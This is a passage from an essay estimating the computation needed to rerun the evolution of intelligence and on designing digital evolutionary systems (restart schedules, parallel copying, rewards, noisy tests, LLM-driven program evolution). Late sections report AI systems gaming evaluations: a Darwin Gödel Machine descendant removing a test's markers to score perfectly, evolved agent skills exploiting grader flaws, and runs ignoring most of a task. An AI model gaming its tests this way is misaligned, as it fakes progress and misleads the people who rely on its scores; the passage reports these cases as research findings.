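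The last column doesn't depend on the run lasting one year. A run lasting a century would need a hundredth of the speed but the same total computation.

In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that even another century of such progress would not be enough. That conclusion is borderline at the low end of their estimate, because a century would bring almost exactly the 15 orders of magnitude required. With the corrected figure of 10^34, reaching the required power would take about 120 years, and with the most detailed neuron models it would take nearly 190.

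### Cotra's estimate and the missing environment

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report forecasting when AI might have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck. Repeating evolution requires the most computing power of the report's six biological comparisons, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10 percent.

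*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution. She assumes that our average ancestor since the first neurons had a brain like a nematode worm's, which she puts at 10^4 FLOPS, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. These figures give 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

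This is close to the corrected lower end of the 2012 range, but partly by coincidence. Cotra's worm, with a few hundred neurons, needs a tenth as much computing power as a fruit fly with 100,000 neurons at one FLOPS each. Her figure for a human brain, 10^15 FLOPS, is about 10^4 FLOPS per neuron. At that rate, simulating the 10^25 neurons in the 2012 estimate would take about 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the world around its animals as well as their neurons, because neurons need something to respond to. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world must be. His examples range from Minecraft, which needs hardware of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, to a planet as complex as Earth, which might need far more computing power than any existing supercomputer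 has.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that running a machine used to simulate the atmosphere for as long would add 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both figures are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but each covers only a single world, and neither world could hold 10^21 worms.

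Cotra allows each worm 10^4 FLOPS for its brain, so simulating the environment would take more computation than simulating the brains if each worm's share of it exceeded 10^4 FLOPS. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. For an animal with a human-sized brain, a separate copy would add only about 0.05 percent to the computation needed for the brain.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* suggests that playing simple games for an enormously long time might be enough to evolve intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that a close copy of nature is the best environment for this. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger's estimate that simulating every atom would take 10^60 FLOP, which they consider too low. They also tried to work out the simplest environment that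 would be sufficient, but made little progress.

Another estimate, by Ege Erdil, avoids counting neurons. Erdil starts from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then cuts the result by about 11 orders of magnitude, mainly because living things use little of that energy and are far less efficient than this minimum, and gets 10^45 FLOP for a billion years. This may limit how much computation evolution performed, but it doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate it, because a computer can use much more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

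### Paying for luck

All these totals are for one Earth. If only one planet in N evolves human-like intelligence, separate reruns would take N attempts on average, so the expected computation is N times as high. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^44 if N is a thousand, 10^53 if N is a trillion, and 10^1041 under Hard Intelligence, where N is 10^1000.

The observation selection effect hides the value of N, although the self-indication assumption strongly favours small values.

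The estimates start from the first neurons, so if programmers supply working neurons, the computing required doesn't depend on how improbable life or eukaryotes were. Any luck needed afterwards still increases the computing required. So does luck in the first nervous systems themselves, if they had some obscure feature that the programmers don't know to copy.

Erdil raised the problem of N in the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. John Schulman replied that N separate computations are much less useful than one computation N times as long. The hard-steps model supports his reply, because a digital world has no habitable window that closes as its Sun ages. It can keep running and build on the steps it has already completed.

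Suppose a planet has a one-in-N chance of completing n equally hard steps within its habitable window. By Carter's formula, a single run without a deadline would take, on average, n × (N/n!)^(1/n) times the length of that window. The table uses N = 10^20, which Erdil takes from the grabby-civilizations model.

| Hard steps | Average number of separate Earth-length runs | Average length of one unlimited run |
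|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 windows |
| 2 | 10^20 | 14 billion windows |
| 6 | 10^20 | About 4,300 windows |
| 10 | 10^20 | About 220 windows |

With ten hard steps, luck therefore adds only about two orders of magnitude to the computing needed. Erdil's rougher calculation gives a factor of 100. With a single hard step, one longer run is no better than many short ones, so the full factor of N remains. The saving also disappears if runs get stuck in dead ends, because running them longer doesn't free them.

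Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil expects luck to add at most six orders of magnitude to the computing needed. Erdil also argues that luck might add nothing if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the past 10 million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. That seems too optimistic, because the last hard step could easily have come just before humans. If that step usually takes a trillion years, a digital rerun would usually have to simulate about a trillion years of evolution to repeat it.

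### What engineers could skip

Engineers could also make the search more efficient than evolution by selecting for intelligence directly and setting tests that get harder in small steps. Natural selection favours a cleverer animal only if the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as a longer childhood. In dangerous places, animals may die before they benefit from learning.

Researchers simulating evolution could leave out immune systems, since much of the selection on animals has been driven by their arms race with parasites. They could also stop repeating mutations that have always been lethal, and use what they learn from one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. They might also be able to judge an organism by a short test instead of simulating its brain for a lifetime.

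The estimates above count only neurons, starting roughly when nervous systems first appeared, so they already leave out the billions of years in which cells evolved their basic chemistry. We shouldn't reduce them again just because computers run on electricity and don't need to evolve molecules that supply energy.

Shulman and Bostrom expect large savings but can't say how large. They write that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The table applies these savings to Cotra's total and to the highest total from the 2012 estimate, without correcting for luck.

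| Orders of magnitude saved | Starting from 10^41 FLOP | Starting from 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^46 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 |

The lowest figure is one second's work for the K computer. The highest would have kept it busy for about 10^23 years.

### Comparison with training runs

Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an outside estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite. In Cotra's calculation, evolution used that much computation every two seconds. Her total for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is enough for about 5 million billion such training runs.

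The largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 are still far smaller than Cotra's total for repeating evolution. Erdil estimates in a comment that training computation grew by six to seven orders of magnitude over the previous decade. If that pace continued after GPT-4, the largest runs of 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, or 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, not a published figure. Even if the true figure is 100 times higher, Cotra's total is more than 10^11 times larger than that. On her figures, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP could repeat evolution only if engineers reduced the computation needed by about 14 orders of magnitude and luck in Earth's history added nothing to the total.

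GPT-4 can write, translate and program, though training it took a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. One participant in the same discussion took the success of deep learning (training large neural networks) as proof that evolutionary estimates are irrelevant. Erdil replied that these estimates are upper bounds on what AI might need, so succeeding with less computation doesn't contradict them. He is right, but that success is evidence against the view that AI must use as much computation as evolution did.

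The amount of computation used to train a language model doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve, because the model learns from text that people wrote. That text contains languages, proofs, programs and explanations, which exist only because human brains had already evolved and human culture had been accumulating knowledge for thousands of years. The training computation doesn't include the work that produced them. Engineers also chose the network's design and the training method, and they could discard whatever didn't work.

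*Computation complexity of AGI design* similarly distinguishes finding a design from copying one. It suggests that evolution may have found human intelligence only by extreme luck. Designing a comparable mind from nothing could then be beyond any realistic computer, while copying the human brain would still be possible. The mathematical argument is weak. Commenters objected that a problem can be intractable in general and still be easy at the size that matters, and the author later called the treatment of selection effects oversimplified. But the distinction doesn't depend on the mathematics. Learning from human text copies the products of human brains rather than their wiring, and it too can take little computation even if N is enormous.

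Language models are still some evidence for the argument from problem difficulty, since they show that engineers can get a wide range of abilities from fairly simple learning methods. To measure how hard intelligence is to evolve, researchers would need to evolve digital organisms that start without human text or a brain design taken from animals, and count the runs that failed.

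## Designing digital evolutionary systems in the light of these estimates

Anyone trying to evolve intelligence on a computer may face the same kinds of delay as life on Earth did, but can intervene. The right intervention depends on the cause of the delay. Restarting a run saves time if it is stuck in a dead end, but loses progress if it is halfway through a series of slow steps.

| Cause of a long wait | Design that helps | Design that doesn't |
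|---|---|---|
| The environment lacks something necessary, as the early Earth lacked oxygen | A different environment | More or longer runs in the same one |
| Populations get stuck in dead ends | Restarts, and several kinds of population at once | Longer runs |
| A step needs a rare combination of changes | Rewards for intermediate stages, or a start with the combination built in | Restarts |
| Several slow steps must happen in order | Longer runs, and copying any population that passes a step | Many short runs |

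A drawback of starting later, with neurons supplied by programmers, is that every run has the same kind of neuron. If that kind can't support a complex brain, no run can evolve one.

### When to abandon a run

In the earlier example, now measured in simulated years, half of all runs have an expected time of 1 Gyr and half have 1,000 Gyr. A run that continues until it succeeds takes about 500 Gyr on average. If researchers instead stop any run that hasn't succeeded by 5 Gyr and start a new one, about half of the runs succeed, and because successful runs end early, the average run lasts 3 Gyr. The expected total is the average length of a run divided by its chance of success, which is 3/0.5, or 6 Gyr.

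| Stop each run after | Chance that a run succeeds | Average length of a run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Gyr | 4.8% | 0.1 Gyr | 2.0 Gyr |
| 1 Gyr | 32% | 0.8 Gyr | 2.6 Gyr |
| 5 Gyr | 50% | 3 Gyr | 6 Gyr |
| 50 Gyr | 52% | 25 Gyr | 47 Gyr |
| Never | 100% | 500 Gyr | 500 Gyr |

The shortest cutoff does best only because the constant-rate model allows a run to succeed from its first moment. If every run needed 3 Gyr of preparation before it could succeed, a cutoff of 2 Gyr would never work. The best cutoff would be about 5.2 Gyr, with an expected total time of about 10 Gyr.

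Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) studied this problem for any program with a random running time. If you know the distribution of running times, no strategy beats stopping every run at one well-chosen cutoff. If you don't, you can use run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., and the expected total running time will exceed the best possible by no more than roughly a logarithmic factor. With a unit of 1 Gyr, this schedule takes about 2.9 Gyr on average in the half-and-half example. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* describes how to learn a schedule from earlier runs when one schedule must serve many different problems.

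Restarting saves time only if it changes whatever made the run slow. If every run has an expected time of 1,000 Gyr, the expected total is 1,000 Gyr with any cutoff, because a run that has failed for 5 Gyr has the same expected time left as a new one. In a system like Avida, a new random seed changes which mutations occur and when, but not the instruction set or the rewards, so it can't help if those make runs slow.

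Researchers can reduce the risk that every run has the same slow rate by varying the ancestor, the instruction set and the environment between runs. Most of the variants may be no better than the original. But if one design in ten had an expected time of 1 Gyr and the rest had 1,000 Gyr, picking a design at random for each run and stopping each run at 5 Gyr would give an expected total of 44 Gyr of simulated time before the first success.

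### When to keep a run going

If evolving human-like intelligence takes several slow steps in a fixed order, it is better to lengthen runs than to add more of them. Under Carter's t^n rule, doubling the length of a run multiplies a small chance of completing n such steps by 2^n, or 64 for six steps, whereas doubling the number of runs only doubles the overall chance.

Suppose three steps each have an expected time of 100 Gyr, and the budget allows 50 Gyr of simulation. One run of 50 Gyr has a 1.4 percent chance of completing all three. Ten runs of 5 Gyr have a combined chance of 0.02 percent, about 70 times lower.

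If slow steps and dead ends both occur, researchers can save copies of the population at regular intervals, much as Lenski's laboratory freezes its bacteria. When a run stops making progress, they can restart from a recent copy with new random mutations. If those attempts also fail, they can try an earlier copy. This takes much less computation than starting from the beginning, although they may not know when the population entered the dead end.

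### Copying a success to every machine

Machines running in parallel can finish sooner if they share progress than if they run independently. Suppose each machine starts with the same population, and as soon as one population completes a step, researchers copy it to all the other machines. With M machines and a constant rate, the expected wait for each step falls from α to α/M. The table applies this to the three steps, each with an expected wait of 100 Gyr on one machine, and gives the expected simulated time until one machine has completed all three.

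| Machines | Independent runs | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 Gyr | 300 Gyr |
| 10 | 97 Gyr | 30 Gyr |
| 1,000 | 17 Gyr | 0.3 Gyr |

Independent runs use additional machines inefficiently because the same machine has to be lucky at all three steps. With copying, a different machine can be lucky at each step. The total computation then stays at 300 Gyr regardless of the number of machines, compared with 17,000 Gyr for the thousand independent runs.

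Chemists use the same method, called parallel replica dynamics, for molecules that stay in one arrangement for a long time and then suddenly change to another. *Numerical Analysis of Parallel Replica Dynamics* (2012) explains how N copies, each running for a time t/N, can replace a single simulation of length t. Engineers can also apply the method to other rare events. In *Simulating the stochastic dynamics and cascade failure of power networks* (2018), when a power line fails in one copy, every copy restarts from that one.

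*Extending ab initio plasma-surface simulations to experimentally relevant scales* (2018) notes that the method needs a constant rate. Running many copies does little to shorten a wait that consists of necessary preparation. For example, if a thousand copies of Lenski's original bacteria had each been grown for a few hundred generations, probably none would have evolved citrate use.

*General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2012) analyses populations that evolve on separate islands and sometimes send copies of their best individuals to other islands. Suppose fitness rises through a series of levels, and an island at level i has a chance of at least s_i of reaching a higher level in each generation. The average number of generations one island needs to reach the top level is then at most the sum of 1/s_i over all the lower levels.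 With μ islands that all exchange their best individuals every generation, the bound falls to about 1/μ of that sum, plus a delay proportional to the number of levels.

One of their examples resembles the ordered search for METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. A program has to set n binary digits correctly, in order from left to right. One island takes time proportional to n². With n islands, all connected to each other, the time is proportional to n. A ring of about √n islands, each connected only to its neighbours, still reduces the time to one proportional to n^1.5. In both cases, the total number of organisms tested grows no faster with n than it does for one island.

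Copying can also trap every machine in the same dead end, because the population that completes a step first may have taken a route that leads to one. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) describes a problem that researchers constructed to show the value of keeping islands apart for a while. Islands that alternate between isolation and exchange solve it in polynomial time, while permanently isolated islands and a single mixed population both need exponential time. It is therefore safer to copy a success to most of the machines and leave the rest alone.

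Researchers also have to recognise when a population has completed a step. This is easy for a logic function but much harder for a change like the preparatory mutations in Lenski's bacteria, whose importance only became clear from replay experiments years later.

### What to reward

Rewarding intermediate stages is the most direct way to shorten the wait for a rare combination of changes, because selection can then keep each change as it appears. In Avida, no population evolved the function EQU unless the experiment also rewarded some simpler functions.

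Nobody has a list of the intermediate stages in the evolution of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an artificial environment that favours abstract reasoning and general problem-solving over fast instinctive reactions or very good eyesight. AI programs already develop in abstract worlds such as theorem-proving and simple games. But a series of tests that seems gradual to its designers may contain a jump that evolution can't make, and skill at the early tests may not help with the later ones.

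Rewards can also lead a population into a dead end. If simulated robots in a maze are rewarded for getting closer to the exit, they may settle in a blind alley that ends just beside it. Novelty search drops the goal and rewards organisms for behaving differently from earlier ones, so the robots eventually leave the alley. However, a large world offers endless new behaviours, most of them useless. Quality-diversity methods compromise by keeping the best organism of each type, even if another type currently scores higher.

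Any such scheme needs to preserve real improvements once it finds them. In Arthur's model, if correct letters change back too often, the search becomes no better than random guessing. Noisy tests can cause a similar failure by leading researchers to discard good variants and keep lucky ones.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the evolution of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The methods tested leave the model unchanged and evolve the material around it, such as prompts and written instructions called skills. One pool of 100 skills did contain useful variants, since agents given the best skill solved 57.5 percent of test tasks, compared with an average of 49.2 percent across the pool.

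In a second pool of 100 skills, practical selection methods could not find the better ones. Comparing two skills by their scores from one attempt at each task identified the better skill 49.7 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Language models acting as judges did no better. Zeng and colleagues also retested the products of 16 evolutionary runs. Scores recorded during evolution had risen by 7 to 9 percentage points, but in the retests the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

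More testing helps, but the number of tests needed grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference between the variants. On their noisiest benchmark, repeated scores for the same material had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. By their formula, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two fixed variants would then take about 320 evaluations of each, and a half-point difference would take four times as many.

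Evolution finds errors in the test more easily than it finds small improvements, because exploiting one error can raise the score on nearly every task. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for these methods and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90 percent of the gain. Often the sentence told the agent to use the only answer format that the grader accepted. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

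The near-chance result comes from one benchmark and from models with fixed weights. Zeng and colleagues point out that programs with exact, repeatable scores may not have this problem, but they didn't test any. A digital organism that must produce exactly the right output, as in Avida, is easy to score, but one that has to show general intelligence in varied situations would probably be much harder to score reliably.

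### Passing on what an organism learns

Biological offspring inherit their parents' genes but, for the most part, nothing their parents learned. Digital organisms can inherit both under a Lamarckian scheme, for example by receiving a copy of a parent's trained neural network. Humans similarly pass on what they learn through cumulative culture.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly populations adjust to a sudden change in their environment. In each generation, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which allows them to reproduce. In the main example, the chance that a particular action is the successful one rises from 40 to 60 percent. At the time of the change, one individual in 10,000 already follows the best strategy for the new conditions, and the rest still follow the old one.

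In the Darwinian scheme, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population adapts only as the better lineage spreads. In the Lamarckian scheme, individuals outside that lineage also close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and pass on the result. In the agent-directed scheme, they first try one or more variants of their behaviour, keep the best, and then learn as before. Lo and Zhao measure the growth that a population loses because its behaviour doesn't suit the environment.

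| Scheme | Long-run rate of improvement per generation | Generations to cut the lost growth by 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are fairly close, but the Darwinian scheme takes much longer because the better lineage starts rare and has little effect until it becomes common. The Lamarckian rate is −2 ln(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes in each generation. The Darwinian rate is 2Δ, where Δ is the growth advantage of the better lineage. In this example, learning has to close at least 7.8 percent of the gap per generation to give the higher long-run rate.

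Learning also uses computing power. On these figures, the Lamarckian scheme needs less computation overall only if each of its generations uses less than about 6.6 times as much as a Darwinian one. Trying more variants has diminishing returns, since ten variants per generation reduce the time only from 6.2 to 3.9 generations.

These figures don't show that Lamarckian inheritance would speed up a hard step by the same factor. The model has no mutation, and learning in it always moves towards the best behaviour, which some individuals already have, whereas a hard step is difficult because nothing guides the search towards the solution. Inherited learning could help evolution reach the next step sooner by quickly improving what it has already found, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

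If the test favours the wrong behaviour, inherited learning moves Lo and Zhao's agents towards it just as quickly as it would towards the right one, and having more variants speeds this up. In their model, natural selection eventually corrects the population because reproduction still depends on the real environment. In many digital systems the test decides which organisms reproduce, so nothing corrects the error unless people check the results independently.

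### Current systems start near the end

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), it keeps a population of programs, asks language models to propose changes, scores the results and uses the best programs in later rounds. The language models receive no further training on the problem. Users of OpenEvolve, an open-source version, supply a working program with the changeable parts marked, a fitness function and a limit on the number of rounds, according to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026).

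These searches are tiny by evolutionary standards. The AlphaEvolve runs in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested about 6,400 programs each, at an estimated language-model cost of $5,400 to $5,500 per run, whereas each population in the main EQU experiment tested about 12 million genotypes on average. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records for fitting circles into a given space, using a single script with no separate islands, at a cost of $28. Small searches do not always succeed, however. In *RadonBench* (2026), a similar search used GPT-5.6 Sol to make 20 changes to a program for a geometry problem, and its best programs scored 0.745 out of 1.

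Other systems apply the same process to themselves. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which AI agents modify their own code, test the modified versions and keep the successful ones for later generations. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. AIDE² (2026), a research agent, also repeatedly rewrites itself.

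These systems need so few trials because they skip most of what evolution had to do. They start with language models trained on human text, people choose the problems, and the search usually begins from a program that already works. A language model can also make several coordinated changes at once, which would require a rare combination of random mutations. The number of trials, like the computation used in training, therefore doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve.

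*Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) shows that a language model can also get stuck on a particular program, with no chance of proposing an improvement even though better programs exist. Adding a different model can help if it makes different kinds of proposals. This is another reason to vary the source of new variants between runs, as well as the random seed.

Researchers using these systems also have to choose between longer runs and more runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) notes that in existing systems, people set the population size and number of generations by hand. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds for each combination.

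They found that no single way of splitting the budget between the number of runs and the length of each run was best. On a scheduling task called PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds. On one task, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first with forty. More runs also exposed a faulty test. On a task with 100 transactions to schedule, two of one method's forty runs achieved record scores by scheduling one transaction and ignoring the other 99.

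### What to measure in pilot runs

Oved and colleagues could compare every split of the budget without extra runs because they had recorded the score of every candidate in order. They still had no way to predict the best split without first running the full set. A pilot for a large evolutionary project should therefore record enough to show where time is being lost:

- the time at which each run completes each recognisable stage, and the time at which unfinished runs stop
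- the computation used at each stage, including the cost of testing organisms
- saved populations and full ancestries, so that researchers can restart from any point
- the ancestor, environment and random seed of every run
- new scores for a sample of accepted and rejected variants, from tests that played no part in selection

Ellis and Castro prove that two runs with the same best score can have different chances of improving, because the system's next proposals also depend on the rest of its history. They analysed more than 760 runs and conclude that only repeated runs can show whether a system is limited by its source of variants, search method, budget or scoring. For example, if the scoring gives every failed variant the same mark, a bigger budget may not help.

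Suppose a pilot has 100 runs of 1,000 machine-hours each, and the target requires three stages. The table shows a possible result. Each expected time is the total waiting time divided by the number of successes, as with the unfinished Avida runs.

| Stage | Total waiting time | Runs that passed | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50,000 hours | 80 of 100 | 625 hours |
| Second | 48,000 hours | 4 of 80 | 12,000 hours (95% interval 4,700 to 44,000) |
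| Third | 2,000 hours | 0 of 4 | At least 670 hours (95% confidence) |

Only 2,000 of the pilot's 100,000 machine-hours went to the third stage, so the pilot barely tested it. Researchers could learn much more by copying the four successful populations to all 100 machines, 25 copies of each, and running them for another 1,000 hours. If none of the copies passed, the lower limit would rise to about 34,000 hours. If several copies of one population passed and no copies of the others did, that population's history is probably the reason, and further runs should start from it.

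Saved populations can also help identify the cause of a delay. If restarts from an early copy succeed and restarts from a late copy fail, the run probably entered a dead end in between. If late copies succeed more often, the population was building up to the step and needed more time. If every run in one environment stops at the same stage while runs in another pass it, something is probably missing from the first environment. If no run passes the stage in any environment, we can't tell from the data whether the combination it requires is rare or impossible.

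Researchers cannot use a pilot to estimate the expected time for the final stage until a run has completed it, and if the target is human-like intelligence, completing it once is the purpose of the whole project. They would have to commit to that stage knowing only a lower limit on how long it takes. They could still release the budget in portions and decide after each one whether to continue the runs, go back to an earlier saved copy or change the environment.
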